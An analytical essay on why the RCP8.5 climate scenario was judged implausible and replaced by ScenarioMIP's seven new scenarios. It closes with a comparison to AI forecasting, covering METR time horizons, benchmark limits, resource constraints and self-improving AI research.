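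Even a perfect match with RCP8.5 up to 2020 would be little evidence about 2100. The years from 2005 to 2020 are less than a sixth of the period that RCP8.5 covers, and they include most of China's coal boom. Much of what makes RCP8.5 extreme comes later, including the large-scale production of liquid fuel from coal. Similarly, the height of Pielke's son at 16 exactly matched the nine-foot scenario. Judging an AI scenario by how well it fits the past two years has the same problem.

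A few years of flat coal use do not prove that it will stay flat until 2100, and the consortium doubted that recent trends are much help in predicting emissions decades from now. To rule out RCP8.5, Hausfather and Peters also needed reasons to expect the trend to last, such as the falling cost of clean energy and the limits on recoverable coal.

Schwalm and colleagues argued that planners looking to 2050 should choose RCP8.5 over RCP4.5 out of caution, because the IEA's projections leave out the extra carbon that the land and oceans may release as the world warms. They also cited the 35 percent estimate co-written by Nordhaus as evidence that emissions could still exceed RCP8.5 by 2100. They are right about the extra carbon, but it may not justify a scenario as high as RCP8.5. Hausfather, in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* (2024), notes that at the high end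 of current estimates, this effect would raise the CO2 concentration under RCP4.5 to about the level of RCP6.0. A planner could still use RCP8.5 as a stress test, but would then be choosing it for the harm it would do, not for its match with past emissions.

### How much of the difference is real progress?

If RCP8.5 was unlikely from the beginning, the world cannot take full credit for avoiding the scenario's warming. Hausfather and colleagues tried to estimate how much credit the world deserves.

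They began with the new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies and leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C, which is 1.7°C more. (Hausfather's separate calculation gave 4.9°C, which would make the gap larger.) They then took the baselines in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report, which lead to about 3.5°C on average, as a rough guide to where the world had been heading, and concluded that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C is the difference between RCP8.5 and an average baseline, so it reflects the choice of RCP8.5 as an unlikely starting point rather than a change in the world.

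Other estimates made before the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change give some support to the 3.5°C figure. The IEA expected 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies, expected 3.6°C. By 2026 Climate Action Tracker had lowered its figure to 2.6°C, which suggests an improvement of about 1°C.

But no one can observe what would have happened without these changes, and Hausfather and colleagues call this counterfactual "inherently unknowable". The estimated improvement depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Hausfather wrote in 2024 that the median baseline at the time of the RCPs led to about 4°C of warming. Using that figure instead of 3.5°C raises the improvement from 0.7°C to 1.2°C.

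| Assumed warming by 2100 without recent changes | Reduction from real change | Due to the unlikely starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5°C (average baseline in the IPCC's 2022 database) | 0.7°C | 1.0°C |
| 4.0°C (median baseline at the time of the RCPs) | 1.2°C | 0.5°C |
| 4.5°C (RCP8.5 itself) | 1.7°C | none |

Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that their database probably makes the improvement look too small. Modellers produced many of its scenarios after 2011, when clean energy had already become cheaper, so the baselines include some of the progress the comparison is supposed to measure.

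The coal argument suggests an error in the other direction. Pielke says that the RCPs and SSPs all assume a return to coal. If he is right, averaging many baselines does not remove the error, because nearly all of them share it. The average baseline would then be too high, and the real improvement could be less than 0.7°C. The average is also not necessarily the most likely outcome, since published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures.

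The two sides also explain the falling cost of solar power differently. Pielke says solar panels had been getting cheaper for fifty years, and that the RCPs wrongly assumed the decline would slow. In his view, later price cuts only continued a trend that a good baseline would have included. Hausfather and colleagues reply that the trend owed a lot to government support. The US government paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised solar power in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in it.

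Both accounts could be true, since a trend can be fifty years old and still depend on public money. It is hard to decide what a baseline without climate policy should assume. The price of solar power might well have fallen more slowly, as the RCPs assumed, if governments had stopped supporting it. With continued support, the price would probably have kept falling, but many people would not call that a world without climate policy. The 0.7°C estimate counts policy and technology together, which avoids this problem but means that it does not show how much governments achieved.

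Economic growth complicates the comparison further. In a 2021 study that Pielke quotes, he and three colleagues compared the IPCC's baselines with actual emissions and with energy projections to 2040. Emissions were well below the baselines, and one of the main reasons was that incomes per person had grown more slowly than the modellers expected. Slower income growth isn't a success for climate policy, and it doesn't show how much coal is in the ground.

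### "Never plausible" or "became implausible"?

Hausfather and Pielke now agree about most of the facts. Both say that RCP8.5 was not the expected future without climate policy and that it is implausible today. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible", although they think a doubling was possible. Hausfather also accepts that there is probably too little recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2019 he and Justin Ritchie, one of the two researchers who made the coal argument, wrote that about 3°C of warming was the new business as usual. Their reasons were that the world had begun to move away from coal and that the coal boom of the 2000s had been a poor guide to the long term.

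Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "plausible". Pielke considers a scenario plausible if its assumptions fit the theory and evidence available when its designers write it. By that definition, a scenario cannot become implausible later, because later events don't change what people knew at the time. ScenarioMIP uses "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which can change from year to year. The IPCC similarly said in 2022 that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" since its previous assessment but that it could not rule them out.

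Pielke's definition raises the question of what the designers could have known. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism in 2016 and 2017, several years after RCP8.5 appeared, but they drew on surveys of coal reserves going back to around 1990. Reserves fell by only about 15 percent after 2000, so most of the decline had probably shown up in the surveys by then. The evidence was therefore probably available in 2011, but energy modellers usually rely on studies that convert tonnes of coal into units of energy, and Rogner and colleagues did not publish their updated conversion until 2012.

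In 2008, a well-informed critic could still worry that the IPCC's baselines put future emissions too low. That year Pielke himself, with two co-authors, criticised the baselines for relying on technology to cut emissions without any policy, an assumption they called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst", as Hausfather recalls. Pielke could consistently think that the baselines assumed too much progress in general and still reject one in which the world burns several times as much coal.

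On this evidence, RCP8.5 itself, with its huge coal use and tripling of emissions, seems never to have been plausible. The wider group of futures in which emissions roughly double by 2100 became implausible over time. Many people took such futures seriously around 2010, but cheaper clean energy has since made them much less likely.

The disagreement about how much credit climate policy deserves is harder to settle. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate physics, has said that the lower range of the new scenarios shows that climate policies reduce warming. Matthew Burgess, one of Pielke's co-authors on the 2021 study, thinks scientists were right to update the scenarios but took too long. In *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* (2026), he calls it "revisionist history" to say that policy is the main reason RCP8.5 is implausible. Hausfather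 and colleagues don't fully take either side. They reject RCP8.5 as the starting point for measuring progress, but still count 0.7°C as progress.

In 2020, Schwalm and colleagues disagreed with both camps about emissions in 2100. Their argument for using RCP8.5 up to the middle of the century is easier to accept, because the pathways lead to similar climates for the next couple of decades. For the same reason, a planner who chose a lower scenario would get much the same results for those years.

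Very high warming is still possible even if RCP8.5's emissions are implausible. Hausfather and colleagues estimate about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more by 2100 under the new medium scenario, given the uncertainty in how the climate and the carbon cycle will respond.

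## How was RCP8.5 retired, and what replaced it?

Van Vuuren and colleagues retired RCP8.5 in one sentence of an April 2026 technical paper on the scenarios for CMIP7, the new round of coordinated climate-model runs. They wrote that the high emission levels of the previous round, represented by SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible" because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. The new scenarios would therefore cover a narrower range of emissions. For support, they cited Hausfather and Peters's 2020 comment in *Nature*. Keywan Riahi, who had led the team that built RCP8.5, was a co-author of the 2026 paper.

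### Who decided, and how

ScenarioMIP, part of the World Climate Research Programme, made the decision. The IPCC assesses the results but does not design the scenarios. Van Vuuren said in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) that the IPCC's input carried no more weight than any other review comment.

The process took almost three years. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, it began in June 2023 with a workshop in Reading, England, which about 40 scientists attended in person and another 40 online. A steering committee of 20 then drafted a design, sent it to an advisory group of about 80 people in late 2023, and invited comments from scientists and other users in May 2024. The journal's public review of the design began in January 2025.

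Gavin Schmidt calls the result a normal update, and he is right that SSP5-8.5 would have been replaced whatever anyone thought of it, because every round of climate-model runs gets a new set of scenarios. But this time ScenarioMIP's designers did not keep the top level of forcing for comparison with older models, because they decided that other standard experiments served that purpose better. That left them free to lower the top of the range, and they also said publicly that the old levels were implausible.

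They also revised the bottom of the range. Many of the old low scenarios assumed that emissions would fall quickly after 2020, but emissions kept rising.

Pielke went further than ScenarioMIP by announcing, in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026), that the new framework had also eliminated SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous round. He later wrote that ScenarioMIP had declared SSP3-7.0 implausible, but Van Vuuren and colleagues applied that word only to the emission levels represented by SSP5-8.5. Pielke was inferring that if the new top scenario is as high as is plausible, anything above it must be implausible. In April this inference was shaky because, by his own calculation, total emissions in the draft version of the new top scenario were only about 9 percent below those of SSP3-7.0. In the final version they are about 26 percent below, which makes his reading more reasonable.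 Still, the designers acknowledge that the future could fall outside their range, and their new top scenario uses an updated version of SSP3-7.0's social storyline.

### What ScenarioMIP means by "plausible"

ScenarioMIP considers a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", but sets no numerical threshold for this. A scenario is implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise.

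The designers distinguish plausibility from likelihood and feasibility. A likely scenario has a relatively high probability, judging by current trends and common expectations, so a scenario can be plausible without being likely. An action is feasible if people could carry it out under realistic assumptions. Feasibility matters most for scenarios with strong climate policy, where the doubt is whether governments and companies could build enough clean energy in time. One possible test of plausibility in general is whether a chain of causes consistent with current knowledge of nature and society leads to the outcome.

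Van Vuuren and colleagues describe plausibility as "a subjective judgment". It also depends on what the scenario is for. Climate modellers can run only a few scenarios, so they may reasonably leave out a future with a 1 in 500 chance, while an engineer designing a dam might still want to prepare for it. ScenarioMIP's verdict on SSP5-8.5 therefore does not rule out studying such high emissions, and van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that other researchers produce scenarios above and below their range.

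Pielke et al. (2022) used a stricter test, which counted a scenario as plausible if its growth in CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry was consistent with observations and with the IEA's near-term projections. This test is easier to check than ScenarioMIP's, and two people who apply it should get the same answer. But it measures the early part of a path, and a world that leaves the path can in theory reach the same emissions later, as Pielke and his co-authors acknowledged. It also allows a scenario to become implausible as new data arrive, which is hard to reconcile with Pielke's argument in 2026 that RCP8.5 could not have *become* implausible.

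### The seven new scenarios

The new scenarios have plain names that describe their emissions. The designers did not name them after temperatures because climate models have not yet projected the temperatures. Hausfather calculated the figures below from the final emissions data, which ScenarioMIP released on 1 September 2026. He used a simple climate model, so the large models may give somewhat different results.

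| Scenario | Design | Net CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, median and 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then a rapid fall to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
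| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a larger overshoot | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Back to 1.5°C by 2100 with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

High describes a world in which countries cooperate less, governments abandon climate policies and clean energy gets cheaper more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest this could happen if residents oppose new wind farms, governments want to protect jobs in fossil fuel industries, or countries struggle to obtain the materials for solar panels and batteries. The designers state that High is neither a "business-as-usual" scenario nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, which rules out the two most common misreadings of RCP8.5.

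Two storylines could have produced emissions this high: a divided world of rival regions, or a rich world powered by fossil fuels, as in SSP5-8.5. The designers chose the divided world because people there would find it harder to adapt to climate change. That choice partly answers a complaint in Pielke's *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?* (2025) that climate researchers treat the most extreme scenario available as the worst case. Pielke asks whether a hot, rich world is worse than a cooler one with mass poverty. The High scenario is less hot than SSP5-8.5, but people in it would be less able to cope with the heat.

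Medium assumes that governments keep the policies in force in 2025 and add no new ones, though technology can still improve. It leaves out pledges and net-zero targets that no policy backs up, so its emissions in 2030 are higher than governments have promised. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario either, and Hausfather thinks governments will probably strengthen their policies, as they have over the past two decades.

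People may ignore this warning. Unlike the four RCPs, the new set has an obvious middle, and one of its seven scenarios is called Medium. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke has already proposed using the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a reference. A range is harder to mistake for a prediction than a single line, but the lower end of this range requires net-zero CO2 emissions by 2100, which goes well beyond continuing today's policies.

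None of the seven scenarios is a baseline without climate policy. Researchers can use Medium to measure the benefits of further climate policy, but they need another source for the benefits of past policy. Similarly, if the town planner replaced her scenario without water meters with one that includes the meters already installed, she could still estimate how much water additional meters would save, but not how much the existing ones save.

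### A world without climate damage

All seven scenarios leave out the damage from climate change. In the High scenario, the world warms by more than 3°C, yet the heat does not reduce harvests, slow economic growth or change how much energy people use.

ScenarioMIP asked for this omission for two reasons. First, researchers who study impacts will combine the climate results with the scenarios' assumptions about population, land and the economy. If those assumptions already included damage from warming, the researchers would count it twice. Second, integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of damage, so any estimate would be partial and somewhat arbitrary.

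As a result, when the designers call High plausible, they mean plausible if warming does no damage. They acknowledge that this condition matters most for the high scenarios. Nobody knows whether leaving out damage makes the projected emissions too high or too low. Damage could lower emissions by shrinking the economy, or raise them by leading people to run more air conditioning and clear new farmland. It could also change politics. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that the world in High-to-Low might adopt strict climate policy because of the impacts people have seen, so that storyline includes the effect of climate damage on voters but not on crops.

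### From April's placeholders to the final figures

Two sets of emissions figures are in circulation because the April paper appeared before the energy modellers had finished. Its figures were illustrative, and the final scenarios have since replaced them.

The final High and Medium scenarios have considerably lower emissions than the illustrative versions. Pielke compared total CO2 from fossil fuels up to 2100 and found that High had dropped from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes, and Medium from 3,098 to 2,528. (These totals are lower than those in the table because they leave out land use.) But the estimated warming hardly changed. Hausfather and colleagues had estimated 3.3°C for the illustrative High and 2.8°C for the illustrative Medium, compared with 3.3°C and 2.9°C in the final versions. A fall of around a fifth in CO2 should have reduced warming by several tenths of a degree, so something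 else probably offset it, such as other greenhouse gases, air pollution that reflects sunlight, or the settings of the climate model.

The top of the range has fallen a long way by either set of numbers. High's 3,820 billion tonnes of CO2 are half of the roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5 over the same years. Annual emissions in 2100 reach 55 billion tonnes in High and 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, compared with about 40 billion today. In Hausfather's calculations, SSP5-8.5 leads to about 4.7°C of warming, 1.4°C more than High. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so this is the first time in four generations that the top of the range has dropped.

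### Why severe warming is still possible

Hausfather and colleagues calculated a 2 percent chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 under April's illustrative Medium scenario. Under the final version, the chance is about 3 percent by 2100 and, if emissions continue along the scenario's path, about 25 percent by 2150.

Under the High scenario, warming has about a 60 percent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 and about a 20 percent chance of reaching 5°C. According to Schmidt, High reaches a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre only about 20 years later than RCP8.5. The change is more reassuring for someone planning a hospital to last until 2080 than for someone planning a sea wall to last until 2150, because the delay may matter less for the wall than the final height of the water.

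The new climate-model runs should capture more of the uncertainty in how the carbon cycle will respond. Groups whose models can simulate the carbon cycle will enter emissions instead of preset CO2 concentrations and let the models calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. If warming weakens the land's ability to absorb carbon in a model, that model's projected temperatures will now reflect it.

Longer runs will also help researchers average model results at 4°C of warming, for which the IPCC had to rely on SSP5-8.5. Most simulations of High will still be below 4°C of warming in 2100, but ScenarioMIP has asked modellers to continue them to at least 2150, by which time more than half should have passed 4°C.

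Warming of less than 4°C can also cause severe harm. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC's last assessment rated the risks at any given level of warming higher than earlier assessments did. A planner who replaces SSP5-8.5 with High should therefore update the damage estimates as well as the temperature.

### The political reception

American conservatives had objected to RCP8.5 long before ScenarioMIP dropped it. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation published Project 2025, a set of proposals for a second Trump term. One proposal was for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5.

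In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that listed RCP8.5 among examples of federal agencies using science misleadingly. The order described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had made much the same points in 2020. But the order also criticized agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use for a high-end case.

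Hausfather called the order's focus on RCP8.5 bizarre, saying researchers had already shifted away from it after the IPCC's last assessment. Pielke answered with Google Scholar counts of 17,000 articles using RCP8.5 from 2018 to 2021 and 16,900 from 2022 to early June 2025. The second period is shorter, so the yearly rate had risen. Researchers may have begun to describe the scenario more carefully, but they were still using it.

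On 16 May 2026, about five weeks after the ScenarioMIP paper appeared, Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social network. He wrote that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

Trump's post contained two errors. The committee was presumably the IPCC, which had neither written the paper nor developed RCP8.5. Four days later, the IPCC said it "does not own" the scenarios. Trump also treated an exploratory scenario as a prediction. The climate scientist Robert Kopp points out in Rutgers University's *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* that the two serve different purposes.

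Like Trump, some news outlets confused ScenarioMIP with the IPCC. Pielke's *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* translates a front-page headline in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant as "UN Climate Panel Drops Doomsday Scenario". Even Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the IPCC might drop the scenario. Several newspapers also said the change was made quietly, although ScenarioMIP had asked for public comments more than once.

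Some replies to Trump exaggerated in the other direction, giving climate action too much credit for making RCP8.5 implausible. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had not been implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". A University of Melbourne headline credited the change to climate action. Hausfather and colleagues were more careful and counted only part of the drop from RCP8.5 as real progress. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quotes Hausfather as accepting that part of the criticism was reasonable.

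### Is the new High scenario too high?

Several critics think ScenarioMIP did not lower the top of the range enough. Jean-François Lamarque, a climate scientist who commented on the draft paper, asked whether the designers had ignored the criticism of RCP8.5, since they had ended up with something close to that scenario. AEI's *The apocalypse machine rolls on* quotes his view that the upward bend in the High scenario's emissions "seems hard to justify". Liebreich called the April version a huge improvement but "still too high to be truly plausible".

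Both assessed versions of High with higher emissions than the final one, so the final version's lower emissions answer part of their objection. The dispute over how much coal and other fossil fuel people could extract also applies to High, though less strongly than to RCP8.5.

The rest depends largely on politics. Hausfather and colleagues note that the Trump administration is rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open. This makes a rollback easy to imagine, at least in one country. The High scenario requires a much broader one, in which many governments abandon climate policy and clean energy loses momentum even where it is already the cheapest option. The designers acknowledge that they had to push some assumptions to the limit to make High as high as plausible, and they expect people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios.

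Pielke also worries that people will treat High as a baseline, as they did RCP8.5. He accuses van Vuuren of already doing so by telling De Volkskrant that 3.5°C of warming would be bad enough. The accusation seems unfair, because van Vuuren was describing the top of the new range, and he told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is on course for 2.5°C to 3°C. But a newspaper reader who sees only the higher number could easily mistake it for the forecast.

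## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of AI scenarios with RCP8.5. Two web searches and a search of research preprints in late 2026 found none, although a wider search might. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how closely the two fields resemble each other.

### What the two fields have in common

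Like RCP8.5, a scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe usually requires several things to happen: developers build much more capable systems, a company or government puts them in charge of something important, the safeguards fail, and people cannot undo the damage in time. These steps may occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, a race between companies could speed up development and weaken the safeguards.

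Policy can change any of these steps. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, lists clean-air laws, fracking, cheaper renewable energy and the reversal of climate policies among the events that were hard to predict when earlier scenarios began. A new law or a ban on exporting chips could make an AI scenario inaccurate just as easily.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, argues that researchers should model AI futures as branching paths in which society and technology affect each other. It also points out that public awareness of a danger can change what people decide. If a scenario frightens legislators into acting and the catastrophe never happens, it will be hard to tell whether the warning worked or the danger was never real. Hausfather and Pielke face a similar problem in judging how much credit climate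 policy deserves.

Both fields also rely on a few well-known scenarios. Climate modellers have the resources to run only a handful. AI analysts could write hundreds, but most readers will hear of only one or two, such as AI 2027, a detailed story of very fast progress published in April 2025.

People in both fields have reasons to alarm or to reassure. When ScenarioMIP dropped SSP5-8.5, the newspaper The Australian wrote that scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts", as McSweeney and colleagues report. In AI, the same extreme claim can suit opposite sides. Coal companies had no reason to advertise the warming in RCP8.5, but a company that sells AI benefits if investors believe its product will soon transform the world, and a campaigner may make the same prediction in order to stop the company. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observe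 that some of the industry's strongest critics share the belief of many AI chief executives that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would overcome every obstacle. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each side has its own reason to make the claim.

### Does AI have an equivalent of the watt?

Climate researchers can describe very different scenarios in one physical unit, watts per square metre of forcing, so they can say that the forcing in one scenario is twice that in another. They also have models, tested against past climate, that turn a forcing into a range of temperatures. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the unit or the models.

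*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with the Celsius scale. One degree always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark has no fixed meaning. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative, and raising it further would matter less. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so it cannot settle whether progress is speeding up.

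The closest thing to a common unit is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to attempt it. It then has an AI model attempt every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

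The result is in hours, but it measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

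Equal multiples of the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may have been easy in some periods and hard in others, even where the line on METR's chart is straight.

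### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The two end points give a slightly slower pace. Growing from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. The rates can differ because one comes from a trend fitted to many models and the other from a line between two of them.

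A more serious problem is that the two measurements come from different sets of tasks. METR's older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The new set includes much longer tasks. The change of test could therefore have made the rise from 1 to 27 hours look larger or smaller than it really was.

METR (2026) estimated in March that, even within one set of tasks, the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The table shows how an error of that size in the latest figure would change the doubling time. It also includes a 40-hour horizon, because Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that models can now finish tasks that take people about a work week.

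| Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings since March 2025 | Average time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 3.75 | 5.3 months |
| 27 hours | 4.75 | 4.2 months |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | 3.8 months |
| 54 hours | 5.75 | 3.5 months |

So the horizon itself is much less certain than the fact that it has been growing fast. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not test for this.

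The evidence on how long tasks take humans is weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most now. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

### Forecasts have missed in both directions

The history of RCP8.5 might suggest that extreme forecasts usually turn out too high. In AI, recent errors have gone both ways.

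In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A business-as-usual projection of that trend would have given a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the figure METR reported.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5, released that month, reached less than a third of that. Greenblatt still thought progress was about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, which would put it between the old trend and the fast scenario.

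A few months later, a forecast seemed to err in the opposite direction, by being too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the January forecast already felt "much too conservative".

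The November figure of 27 hours is close to that original median. The comparison is imperfect because of the new tasks, and the year was not quite over, but the January forecast now looks better than it did in March. Cotra had noted in March that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One surprising result with an interval that wide is weak grounds for abandoning a forecast, whether the result is higher or lower than expected.

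### Test results and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Much real work is different, and there the record is weaker.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for mathematics and code. This is harder when nobody can tell for months whether an answer was good, as with the choice of a research direction.

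Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, one of them the previous version of Anthropic's Claude Fable, each averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the grading stayed the same, Anthropic's models had closed about half of the remaining gap to 100 percent within weeks.

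*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a larger claim, based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. Naam extrapolated from general benchmark scores that leading models would have a time horizon of nearly 27 hours on METR's tasks in September 2026, at 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's in-house figure was 133 times smaller, or about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolation.

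Naam's figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and Naam acknowledges that the benchmark index may be a poor guide, that Anthropic's models may be further ahead, and that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap of this kind is not surprising. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, because AI does worse when a task is messy or depends on knowledge that only an insider has. A model could have a horizon of a day on one kind of work and 12 minutes on another. An analyst who treats the longer horizon as AI's general ability will overstate what it can do in an office. Using the shorter one could understate what AI can do on some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, which have clear goals and quick feedback.

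### What could limit AI growth?

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi checked RCP8.5 against the coal that people could probably mine. An analyst could do something similar for AI by adding up the chips, electricity, data and money that a scenario requires.

Spending on AI computing cannot keep tripling every year for long. A company that starts at $20 billion a year would spend $1.6 trillion a year after four years and $131 trillion after eight, roughly the annual output of the whole world economy. Investors may stop well before that if the product does not earn enough, so Epoch's results on real work are relevant to the growth of AI as well as to its present ability.

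Electricity supply is slower to expand than spending because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. That is growth of about 15 percent a year across all data centres, including those not used for AI. Anyone proposing a scenario that needs ten times as much electricity by 2030 would have to explain where it would come from.

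The supply of chips provides a similar check over the next few years, because advanced chip factories are few and slow to build. Data is harder to count because, although people have written a finite amount of good text, developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can verify. A shortage of data may therefore slow progress in judgment more than in programming.

However, a limit on chips constrains AI capability less tightly than a limit on coal constrains emissions. A tonne of a given type of coal releases about the same amount of CO2 whoever burns it, but a developer with a better training method can get a more capable model from the same chips and electricity. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, far faster than the projected growth in electricity, so more electricity alone cannot explain the trend.

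The check can therefore rule out a particular scenario more easily than a level of capability. If a scenario requires more electricity than utilities can deliver by 2028, an analyst can reject it as written, but someone might still build an equally capable system another way. The coal argument had the same weakness, since people could burn gas instead, but substitution is probably easier for AI.

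Kapoor and colleagues emphasise a different limit. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags far behind its invention in fields where mistakes can kill.

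This is good evidence against scenarios in which hospitals, courts and factories change completely within a year or two of a new model. It is weaker evidence about how capable the model will be. Organisations can also change their rules. Kapoor and colleagues want them to, and treat the length of clinical trials as a problem to work on, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

### When AI speeds up AI research

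An AI model can help to build the next one, whereas a coal mine does not discover better ways to mine coal. If this help speeds up progress, and faster progress produces models that are better at AI research, the process could reinforce itself. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

Climate scenarios contain feedbacks too, such as the carbon that land and oceans may release as they warm. But that effect does not speed up the burning of coal, and scientists have estimated its strength. Nobody has a comparably tested estimate for feedbacks in AI.

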